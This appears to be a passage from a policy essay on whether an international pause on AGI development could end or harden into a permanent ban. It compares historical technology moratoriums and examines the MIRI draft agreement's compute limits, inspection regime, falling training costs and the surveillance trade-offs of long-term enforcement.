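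In Bostrom's basic timing model, a pause would last forever only if each new generation of decision-makers were more patient than the last, or cared about something the model leaves out. If the risk from launching AGI starts at 80% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, people with sixty years left to live should launch after about 29 years, when the risk has fallen to 60%. Successors who also had sixty years left would agree with that date. But if medicine had improved and they expected to live another hundred years, they would want to wait about 25 years more.

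Bostrom's answer is competition, which works only while a hesitant government has rivals that might launch first.

### Who would benefit from keeping the pause

Officials have a reason to be more cautious than the public would want. They would get more blame for approving a system that causes a disaster than for a refusal that delays a cure for cancer by twenty years, because the patients who die in the meantime would never learn that they could have been saved. Suppose the benefits of AGI would justify up to a 20% risk of disaster, which is odds of one to four. An official who expects fifty times as much blame for a harm as for an equally large missed benefit would accept odds of only one to 200, or a risk of about 0.5%.

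This argument from incentives is plausible, but officials sometimes do lift restrictions. The US government let Anthropic's best models back on the market after twenty days in 2026. Regulators also regularly approve new aircraft and medicines, partly because manufacturers and patients press them to. A complete ban would weaken that pressure, since no company would have a finished product waiting for approval. Elected politicians could overrule the officials and might want credit for economic growth, but voters would also blame them for a disaster.

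Some people would come to depend on the pause for their living. Enforcing it would create work for inspectors, lawyers and firms that track chips. Workers whose jobs AGI could do would also benefit, and Barnett expected some of them to defend the pause for that reason. Companies that sold permitted AI might lobby on either side, because they would want to sell stronger systems but AGI could make their products obsolete.

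The balance between these groups would probably change over time. At the start of a pause, AI developers, chipmakers and their investors would be a powerful lobby for ending it. Twenty years later, many of them would have moved into other businesses, and more people would have jobs that depended on the pause. The strongest objection to this argument is foreign competition, since a government that saw a rival preparing to build AGI would be unlikely to keep the pause to protect its inspectors' jobs.

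### Stigma and the next generation

The stigma that Bostrom feared in 2023 could also prolong a pause by discouraging young researchers from working on AGI while older ones retired. After a few decades, hardly anyone would be able to judge whether AGI had become safe, or have the standing to defend it in public. The pause might then continue because nobody was working to meet the condition for lifting it.

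A badly designed pause could also hold back safety research, even without any stigma, because researchers need powerful models to study. PauseAI would let regulators approve certain training runs for this reason. Carlsmith criticises plans that concentrate on stopping AI and leave safety research and the approval of new systems for later.

The stigma might weaken as new generations grow up, since they may not share the fear of those who lived through the original scare. But they might also get used to a world without AGI. Barnett suggests that people living under a stable world government might, over centuries, come to see technological standstill as natural and desirable. To show that political culture can last, he points out that East Germans are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialists. But the East German state itself lasted only about forty years. One commenter on Bostrom's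 paper guessed, without much confidence, that dictatorships and other lock-ins would all collapse before very long if nobody had superintelligence.

### No country left to compare with

If only some countries pause, their citizens can see what other countries gain from AI. If AGI cures a disease abroad, patients at home will demand the treatment. A worldwide pause removes this comparison, so anyone who wants to lift the pause has to argue from benefits that nobody has seen.

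A worldwide pause would also be easier to start than to end safely. According to Carlsmith, a developer seeking approval for a new system may have to show reviewers its most valuable secrets. Within one country, a neutral regulator can protect them. But if an international body employed Chinese reviewers, the United States would probably assume that its secrets would reach Beijing, where they could help an illicit project. Enforcing a pause on everyone requires sharing much less. Governments might therefore keep a pause they would all like to end, because none of them will let the others inspect its work. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted checks and more neutral reviewers as possible solutions, but still considers the problem a serious obstacle. This is one of the more worrying mechanisms because it doesn't require anyone to be irrational or corrupt.

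Supporters of a pause can reply that the AI still permitted would show people what they were missing. PauseAI wants to ban only the largest general models and allow narrow systems such as those for medical diagnosis. If narrow AI discovered good medicines, voters might well ask what AGI could do. But they might also be satisfied with what they had, and if the medicines lengthened their lives, they could wait longer for AGI. PauseAI's proposed limits would also cover any large general model expected to outperform GPT-4, which would now include ordinary commercial products. People would at least remember those products, so they would have some idea of what they had lost.

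### Three kinds of pause

The risk of permanence depends a good deal on who does the pausing. Bostrom compares a company, a government and a group of governments.

Once AGI became possible, a leading company could use the time before its rivals caught up to take extra safety precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. That competitor might agree to stop too if the danger were very clear, but the pause would still end as more companies reached the same level. The drawback is that the company's lead may last only a few months.

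A government moratorium can last longer than a leading developer's voluntary pause because domestic rivals can't end it by catching up, though foreign competition still limits how long it can last. A moratorium also creates officials and interest groups that might want to keep it. Bostrom fears that if it exempts national security, AI work will move into the military, with less openness and a greater risk of coups. He thinks it might be better in theory to allow AGI once it meets safety standards, but that legislators would struggle to write precise and sensible criteria.

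A tightly enforced international prohibition could avoid some problems of a national moratorium, such as the military exemption. But it would also remove foreign competition, so Bostrom considers it the most likely of the three to become permanent. Loose enforcement would make permanence less likely, but only by letting development continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. He sees less danger in a limited agreement, such as one where the United States and China suspend large training runs for a finite period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

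Who starts a moratorium also affects how easily it can be lifted, which is why Bostrom worries more about mass movements than about practical officials. Officials who paused development to finish a set of tests can lift the pause when the tests are done, without admitting a mistake, but politicians who won an election by promising to stop superintelligence would have to break that promise to lift theirs.

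But popular movements also lose interest, and an obscure technical rule can survive for decades because hardly anyone outside the agency thinks about it. Mass support can also be conditional, since PauseAI campaigns publicly for a pause that ends. Bostrom's distinction seems right for the first few years of a pause, when public anger is fresh, but less certain after that.

### Designing a pause that ends

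Legislators could make the pause expire on a set date unless they renew it. Carlsmith mentions such sunset clauses as a way to keep the institutions behind a pause from becoming entrenched. The clauses would also make it harder to keep putting off the end of the pause, because waiting another year would require passing a law. But legislators can renew a pause repeatedly, or replace it with a lasting ban, as Germany did with its nuclear moratorium. If they don't renew it, the pause may end before AI is safe. Developers who know the date can also stockpile chips, which makes the jump in AI capabilities larger when the pause ends.

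If the law lists the tests that AI has to pass before a safety pause ends, it is harder for other groups to use the pause for their own purposes. People who want to keep it to protect jobs, for example, have to change the law openly. But tests written in 2027 may be useless for the AI of 2045, so somebody needs the power to update them. That person could also keep making them harder.

Scheduled votes let governments respond to new evidence, but the result of a treaty vote depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose twenty states vote independently, and each has a 90% chance of wanting to lift the pause. If lifting it requires unanimity, there is a 12% chance that it will be lifted. If continuing it requires unanimity, a single state can end it. Even if each state were 90% likely to support continuing, the pause would have an 88% chance of ending at the first vote. A two-thirds majority would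 avoid both problems, but the major powers might refuse to let other states outvote them.

Governments could also agree on a target date for superintelligence itself. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI. The two countries spend a cautious decade working on alignment and spreading power widely, keep the arrangement reversible, and reach superintelligence in 2040. A shared date helps researchers and governments plan, but it doesn't bind whoever is in office in 2039, when the decision would be immediate and frightening.

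An expiry date and published tests would probably work better together than either would alone, because the date would force legislators to decide and the tests would give them a basis for the decision. Even then, an international pause would need reviewers whom rival governments trusted with their secrets.

### How to tell whether a pause is hardening

A long pause may simply mean that AI is still dangerous. If safety research fails, governments have good reason to extend the pause, and an extension for that reason can look much like one made out of habit. The response to successful research is more informative. The pause is probably becoming permanent if developers pass the agreed tests and regulators respond by adding new ones without identifying a new danger, or if experts lower their estimates of the risk but support for the pause doesn't fall.

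A change in the reasons people give for a pause can also be a sign that it is becoming permanent. Legislators who adopted it to prevent extinction might later defend it mainly as a way to protect jobs or a traditional way of life. Spending is easier to measure. A government that expects to lift a pause should be paying for safety research and training people to review new systems, so a budget spent almost entirely on enforcement would suggest that the pause might not be lifted.

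The earliest warning that a pause was becoming permanent might come from researchers' careers. If few students entered the field, or scientists who reported that AI had become safer lost their funding, there would be fewer of the people needed to end the pause. One renewal would be weak evidence that the pause no longer depended on the danger that had justified it, but several renewals by growing majorities, while the measured risk was falling, would be strong evidence.

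## What happened to earlier bans on technologies

Scientists and governments have halted or restricted many promising technologies, and both sides of the AI debate cite the results. Sharpe uses past restraint to argue that AGI isn't inevitable. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett sorts moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that governments later turned into indefinite bans. The two groups looked fairly distinct at the time, but the United States has since brought back one restriction from the first group in a stricter form and proposed repealing a different, half-century-old ban.

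| Restriction and start | Fear | Scope | Who carried on | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms), 1974 | Escaped bacteria might spread cancer or drug resistance | Voluntary halt to some experiments | Hardly anyone | Ended in 1975, and the work is now routine |
| Gain-of-function research (making microbes more dangerous in order to study them), 2014 | A laboratory accident might start a pandemic | US federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | Labs with other funding | Ended in 2017, returned in 2025, now a wider funding ban |
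| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Radioactive fallout | Treaty covering the atmosphere, space and under water | France until 1974, China until 1980 | In force |
| Human reproductive cloning, mostly from 1997 | Damaged babies, affront to human dignity | National laws | Nobody has shown a cloned baby | Laws remain |
| Heritable genome editing, mostly from the 1990s | Unsafe changes, designer babies | National laws | One Chinese scientist in 2018 | Laws remain, but startups want to change them |
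| US nuclear power, 1970s | Accidents and waste | Strict licensing, no ban | China, France, South Korea and others | Government is trying to speed up licences |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | An accident like Fukushima | Three-month halt for the oldest plants, then closure of all | France and others | All plants closed since 2023 |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops in the EU, about 1998 | Harm to health and wildlife | Halt to new approvals, then strict rules | North and South America | Lighter rules for some gene-edited plants from 2028 |
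| Civil supersonic flight over US land, 1973 | Sonic booms | National ban | Military jets, and Concorde over the sea | Regulator has proposed repeal |

None of these restrictions legally bound every country. They can show how often bans end, but they provide little evidence about what would happen to a worldwide ban.

### Two research pauses

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The following February, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 doctors could prescribe human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

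The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA research is the best precedent for a pause that ends when it should. But it was easy to end, because the scientists who called for it wanted to do the research and could lift it themselves. It also lasted only about seven months, so no agency or industry had time to form around it.

The US government has paused gain-of-function research twice. According to Reason (2025), the Obama administration stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and a review framework followed in 2017. After Covid-19 emerged, there was suspicion that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The government wrote a stricter review policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump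 instead ordered a new pause that would last "until a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" was in place (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025).

The White House missed its own deadline for writing the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which took almost fifteen months. The policy forbids federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. This includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life. Research that might become dangerous in these ways can get federal money only after an independent body reviews it. Privately funded laboratories can continue such work, because stopping them would require a new law.

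For the most dangerous work, therefore, a pause with a condition for ending it became a funding ban with no end date. Barnett had listed the 2014 pause among those that ended quickly. The new ban is narrow, and a later president could withdraw it, but it shows that a restriction can return after it is lifted. People who think this research could start a pandemic would say that lifting the pause in 2017 was a mistake.

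### Bans that have lasted

The treaty against nuclear tests above ground is the oldest ban in the table. Barnett describes it as a 1958 moratorium that governments codified in 1963, but omits that the moratorium collapsed in 1961. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, the Soviet Union suspended testing in March 1958, and President Eisenhower offered a one-year halt that August. The Soviets resumed testing in August 1961 and the Americans a month later. That October, the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history.

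The 1963 treaty did better partly because it required less. The negotiators had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections inside each other's territory. They banned only the kinds that each side could detect with its existing equipment, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, and their countries kept testing underground. The Wikipedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists 499 tests in the eighteen years before the treaty and 436 in the ten years after it, so the yearly rate rose from about 28 to 44. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout that had frightened the public, but it did not stop countries from developing new weapons.

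In 1996, governments finished negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, but it has not entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Most nuclear powers have kept to an informal moratorium, though India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea tested between 2006 and 2017 (Hall, *30 years later*, 2026). In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

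The American threat followed accusations that China and Russia had carried out very small tests, which both deny. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the monitoring data on the suspected Chinese test in June 2020 as inconclusive. Inspectors cannot visit the site because the CTBT allows short-notice inspections only once it is in force. If the United States resumed underground tests, it would break the informal moratorium but not the 1963 treaty.

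Human reproductive cloning means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. After Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, many countries outlawed the practice, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. After Dolly, scientists cloned dogs, horses and, in China, monkeys, so technical difficulty may not be the main obstacle. But few people want a clone, and most infertile couples who want a child have other options, so these bans are a weak test of whether a ban can hold back a technology that people value.

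Heritable genome editing, which changes genes that children inherit, is a better test because some parents and companies do want it. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) reported that 75 countries prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* notes that he served three years in prison.

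Three startups have considered editing embryos for pregnancies despite the ban, according to Undark (2026). One of them, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026, but its co-founder Cathy Tie soon had another company, Origin Genomics. Tie hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026).

Some opponents of heritable genome editing want only a temporary ban. Three professional bodies in cell and gene therapy repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium in the ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). The biologist Paul Knoepfler also asks for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), after a laboratory at Columbia University reported progress with a more precise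 editing method. The current ban may last for decades more, but many of its defenders don't seem to consider it permanent.

### Strict rules and extended pauses

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). The FAA cites better technology, ways of flying that keep sonic booms from reaching the ground, and growing commercial interest. The ban is still in effect, but the agency hopes to finish its new rules by mid-2027 (AVweb, *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*), and Congress is considering a bill on the subject.

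The 1973 rule limited speed, although the problem was noise. A manufacturer that built a quiet supersonic airliner would still have needed special permission for each flight over the country, so manufacturers had less reason to develop one. A law that banned AI systems at a certain level of capability, however safe they were, could similarly discourage developers from learning how to make such systems safe.

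Few GM crops are grown in the EU, even though it lifted its halt on approving new ones. Governments stopped approvals in about 1998 and resumed them in 2004, after the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a trade complaint. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 each country has been able to forbid the planting of crops that the EU has approved. However, livestock farmers import large amounts of GM soya as feed.

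The EU has now loosened its rules further. On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a separate regime for plants made with newer methods such as gene editing, in the resolution *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*. Plants with small changes that ordinary breeding could also produce will be exempt from most of the GM rules. Governments can still ban the growing of plants with larger changes, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Crops that carry genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules. Inf'OGM, a French site that follows GM policy, reports fierce opposition to the law, which will apply from 2028.

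In both cases, regulators are accommodating a newer version of the technology that seems to avoid the original problem, rather than admitting that the old restriction was wrong. A ban on AGI might end the same way, with an exemption for a new kind of system that looks safer than the ones that frightened people.

American nuclear power is harder to interpret, because cheap gas and high construction costs, as well as licensing, put utilities off. Two new reactors in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months. If few reactors follow, that will suggest that strict rules mattered less than Barnett and Alexander assume.

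Germany's nuclear phase-out is the clearest example of a short moratorium that became permanent, but the three-month halt in 2011 revived a plan that many voters already supported. An earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the plants' lives only a few months before Fukushima. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis, the government postponed the last closures by three and a half months, then closed the plants. Reversing the decision gets harder as workers dismantle them. A ban on AI would be easier to reverse in this respect, as long as people kept the research and could still make the chips.

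### What separates lasting bans from lifted ones

Nine cases are too few for a statistical test, but they suggest some features that help a ban to last.

The most important factor in whether a ban lasts is probably how much people have to give up. Most of the long-lived bans left a decent substitute. Militaries could test nuclear weapons underground, airlines could fly below the speed of sound, and parents who carry a disease gene can often screen embryos instead of editing them. Germany gave up nuclear power, which had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity, but it could burn coal, build wind farms and import power. Recombinant DNA research had no good substitute, and scientists resumed it within a year. By this measure, AGI is a poor candidate for a lasting ban, because its supporters expect more from it than from everything else in the table combined. A ban that allowed narrow AI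 would have a better chance, because people could use that instead.

A technology's military value also makes it harder to ban. Nuclear powers accepted the 1963 partial nuclear test ban, which let them go on improving their weapons, but have never brought the comprehensive ban into force. The new American policy on gain-of-function research allows a faster review when a project is critical to national security. Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union helped launch the 1972 convention that outlawed them, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme into the early 1990s. Governments already see advanced AI as a source of military power, so they would be tempted to exempt their own armed forces or to cheat, and either could lead to AGI despite a ban.

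A ban's success also depends on how many states could break it and how much any one of them could undermine it. Only three powers had to sign the 1963 test ban to stop most atmospheric nuclear testing. France and China stayed out and added to the fallout, but the treaty was still worth having. A ban on AGI, by contrast, would fail as soon as one country built it.

Few countries currently have companies that can train frontier models, so AI is a little like nuclear weapons in 1963, but this may not last. A commenter on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, points out that the materials and skills for a nuclear bomb were far scarcer than those for AI, and stayed scarce for a long time. A machine learning engineer adds that coding models small enough to run on a single commercial chip now match the best models of a year ago.

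The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, partly because underground tests were harder to detect. Instruments can pick up an atmospheric explosion from thousands of miles away, while a very small underground one can be mistaken for an earthquake. Gene editing is also difficult to detect from outside, and the world learned the details of He's experiment largely because he publicised it. AI falls somewhere between these cases, since a large data centre is hard to hide but a better training method might take only a few pages to write down.

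Moral revulsion can help enforce a ban even when violations are hard to detect, because it leads scientists to police one another. It is strongest for cloning and heritable genome editing. It also helped the campaign against nuclear tests, after physicians found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in children's teeth. In November 1961 about 100,000 American women left their homes and offices for a day to demand a test ban. But revulsion can fade, as it did with in vitro fertilisation, which appalled many people before the first birth in 1978. Healthy babies changed most of their minds. Many people fear AI, but revulsion is hard to sustain when people use the technology every day. Superintelligence might provoke a more lasting reaction, since nobody has used it.

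AI's benefits and military value seem to be what make it least suited to a lasting ban, and they are probably the two features that matter most. AI falls in the middle on how easily violations can be detected and how much revulsion it provokes. The number of states able to build AGI is likely to grow, which would make a ban harder to maintain. An ordinary ban on AGI therefore seems more likely to end, be evaded or be narrowed than to last. A disaster could change this by making the revulsion much stronger, as Covid-19 did for gain-of-function research.

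### Hanson's argument from the track record

Hanson thinks history is a reason not to block AI at all. In *This time is always different*, a 2026 post on the same blog, he argues that the last few centuries brought many huge changes, and that most were unprecedented in some way, so worried people had a reason to treat each one as an exception. They often blocked a change across a large region for a time, and he says this went quite badly for the region on average.

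He accepts that each new change probably risks huge losses. But he wants concrete reasons to expect a particular change to be unusually bad compared with earlier ones, and he doesn't find them in the usual claims that AI will be more powerful, develop faster or tell lies. He also regards AIs as humanity's descendants, who might kill their ancestors but probably won't. For the dangers he does accept, he prefers insurance against job losses and a modest use of legal liability.

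He says no committee with the power to hold back a big change until it looked good has ever then allowed it. Such bodies have typically blocked the change indefinitely, and when a block did end, outside forces ended it.

Hanson's claim is slightly too strong. The scientists at Asilomar did roughly what he says has never happened, but they were judging their own research after a few months. The FAA may soon provide a second example. Its stated reasons are mostly technical, which counts against Hanson's claim, but it acted after a presidential order to make the United States the world leader in supersonic flight, which looks more like outside pressure. The EU resumed approving GM crops under pressure from its trading partners.

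Hanson's post doesn't list the blocked changes. When a reader asked which ones he meant, a reply on Overcoming Bias named nuclear energy as "the classic example". The reader answered that the United States had 94 working reactors, China 63 and France 57, and was told that the potential had been vastly larger. Both points seem right, since the restrictions slowed nuclear power in several rich countries without stopping it worldwide.

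The claim that blocking technologies goes badly on average is hard to check without a list of blocked technologies. Among the cases here, blocking nuclear power probably did the most harm, because coal and gas were often used instead and polluted the air. The supersonic ban mainly made some journeys longer. The 1963 treaty appears to have done a lot of good.

Another commenter raised the more fundamental objection that Hanson's evidence comes from regional bans, where people can see roughly what was lost by looking at regions that kept the technology. A worldwide pause would leave no such regions for comparison. The commenter asked what evidence gathered before deployment could outweigh the record of regional bans when the proposed policy is global.

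The objection weakens Hanson's case against a pause, because regional bans may be a poor guide to a global one. But it strengthens his worry about permanence, since regional bans often end because of outside pressure, and a global ban on AGI would face none. Japan, for example, closed itself to most foreign trade and travel in the 1630s and stayed closed until American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854.

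A ban on AGI could also save more than the regional bans could. Germans could watch how other countries' reactors performed and decide whether they had been right to close their own. If AGI killed everyone, people in the countries that had banned it would die too, and nobody would be left to make such a comparison.

### The limits of the record

A third commenter pointed out a bias in Hanson's track record. When opponents are right about a danger, they usually win, and the change never happens. The changes that did happen are therefore mostly the better ones. Their good results don't show that people were wrong to resist the changes that didn't happen. The commenter still thought people who fear AI are probably mistaken.

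Lists of bans have a similar problem, because the choice of cases largely determines the result. Lasting bans look more common if a list includes the 1987 agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, and less common if it includes American alcohol prohibition, which ended after thirteen years even though it was part of the Constitution. Writers tend to remember famous failures and bans that are still in force. They forget short, dull pauses, such as the US regulator's partial halt to consumer genetic screening in 2013, which Barnett does include. Technologies that people dropped early rarely make the list, because they never became valuable enough for anyone to miss.

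It is debatable whether some of these bans have ended. EU regulators resumed approving GM crops in 2004, but farmers there still grow very few of them, so whether the EU's halt has ended depends on whether we count approvals or planting. The cases also aren't independent, since nuclear power appears twice and the bans on cloning and heritable editing come from much the same fears and often from the same laws.

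None of these bans has lasted long enough to show that it is permanent. The 1963 treaty has lasted 63 years, but a ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 50% chance of lasting that long. The supersonic ban could also have seemed durable until June 2025, when the president ordered the FAA to repeal it after just over 52 years.

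## Whether a ban could be enforced for generations

More than sixty years after the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, such tests are still hard to hide. An AGI project will probably get easier to hide, because developers need less money and fewer chips each year to train a model of a given ability. Governments would therefore have to enforce a ban on AGI more strictly over time, unless they also slowed the progress that makes training cheaper.

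### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan for enforcing a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published it in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation. The agreement is meant to halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research.

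The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as much.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and may use only techniques from an approved list.
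- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Developers may not give a model that predates the agreement more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to inspectors. A cluster of 16 could stay private, and would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find and register everything larger, although the smallest of these clusters would probably take until the second year, according to an appendix to the draft.

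People could keep using existing AI. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the chips' work to check that nobody was secretly training new models. They might also slow the connections between groups of chips, since training needs much more communication between chips than running a finished model. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

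The draft also forbids research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, allow training to be spread over scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To detect banned research, officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and offer asylum to whistleblowers. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher admitted that this was one of the plan's weak points and said the slide listing the methods was to some extent a "kitchen sink approach".

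A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site, up to twenty times a year. But each inspection would need the agreement of an executive council whose only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then rely on its spies and satellites. Countries that broke the rules, or refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, would face trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, other governments could sabotage or bomb their data centres, or seize the chips.

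Scher and colleagues expect the ban to last "potentially decades", with a review every three years. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree on which methods work, and once strong protections against misuse exist. But they concede that the ban might fail before then. Governments could end up weighing the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the ban and building it themselves.

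They worry most about new methods. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in one step. A working alternative to deep learning would probably need far less computing power, and they accept that the agreement would not be robust to it.

### How quickly AGI could become cheap

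In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett imagines an international ban that raises the price of computer hardware by 1,000%, which makes it eleven times as expensive. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Undoing the increase takes log₂(11), or about 3.5 halvings:

3.5 × 2 years ≈ 7 years

3.5 × 3 years ≈ 10 years

AI chips have recently improved faster than that. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that the computing power a dollar buys grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate the elevenfold increase would disappear in six years.

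This calculation leaves out software. Better algorithms and training data also reduce the computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, but nobody knows how quickly. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of ten each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The usual older estimate is a factor of three a year. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6 when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16–60.

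Suppose that training the first AGI would cost $1 billion today. If chips improve by a factor c each year and software by a factor s, the time until it costs $1 million is

years = ln(1,000) / ln(c × s)

| Chips improve each year by | Software improves each year by | Years until $1 billion becomes $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | Nothing | 17 |
| 1.49× | 1.6× | 8 |
| 1.49× | 3× | 4.6 |
| 1.49× | 10× | 2.6 |
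| 1.49× | 50× | 1.6 |
| Nothing | 10× | 3 |
| Nothing | 1.6× | 15 |
| Nothing | 1.1× | 72 |

Only a few companies and governments can spend $1 billion on a training run, but many thousands of organisations can spend $1 million. On Ho's best guess, the cost would fall from $1 billion to $1 million in less than three years. At that rate, falling costs would cancel out Matthew Barnett's elevenfold price rise in about eleven months.

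The fastest estimates probably exaggerate the danger to a ban. They measure how quickly developers match what a leading company has already done, and repeating a success is easier than achieving it first. Under a working ban, developers would have no AGI to copy. Trends measured over a few years also may not continue through a thousandfold fall in cost.

### Slowing the research as well

The last three rows of the table show why the MIRI draft restricts research. If chips stopped improving but software still improved tenfold a year, governments would gain only about five months. If software progress also slowed to 10% a year, they would gain about seventy years.

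A limit on training might slow software progress even without a research ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures from 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have looked much smaller if developers hadn't kept using more computing power. Gundlach's factor of 1.6 may therefore be closer to what researchers working secretly with small clusters could achieve.

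But Ho points out that the 88% figure comes from experiments on small models, extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. He also thinks much recent progress has come from better data, including text written by other models. The MIRI agreement would let researchers keep producing such data, because it allows people to run existing AI. In one early example, developers trained a smaller copy of a language model that kept 97% of the original's ability for 3% of the computation. Such copying mostly helps people match what others have already built, so it wouldn't easily take them to AGI.

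If research continued in secret or in other countries, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters of chips. With software improving threefold a year, after two and a half years one H100 could do work that took 16 at the start. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find 100,000 chips in one place and probably easy to find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

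### The surveillance dilemma

Governments that enforce a ban lightly will eventually miss a violator, but enforcement strict enough to last might itself be a disaster. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes the general problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black one, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home, would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world has far stronger policing and global government than it has today.

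AGI would be such a black ball if a single person could build a dangerous one on a home computer. To stop everyone from doing so, the authorities would have to know what people were doing in private. Matthew Barnett quotes Bostrom's description of a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear around the neck at all times. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send a drone or the police.

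Barnett is uncertain, but thinks an AI pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a police state. He compares AI to tax havens. Governments have repeatedly tried to eliminate tax havens, but some countries always find it profitable to offer low taxes, and he expects the profits from AI to be much larger. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence was nearly strong enough.

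The dilemma is serious because, according to Bostrom, a surveillance state that nobody could overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe. Such a state might also last longer than needed, because its rulers would have little reason to give up their powers even if researchers learned to build AGI safely.

Scher and colleagues hope that restricting research will prevent the dilemma from arising. They say it isn't clear that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable. If algorithms stop improving, ordinary computers stay harmless and officials only have to watch specialists. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Watching all of these people would be a serious intrusion, but a much smaller one than making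 all eight billion people wear cameras.

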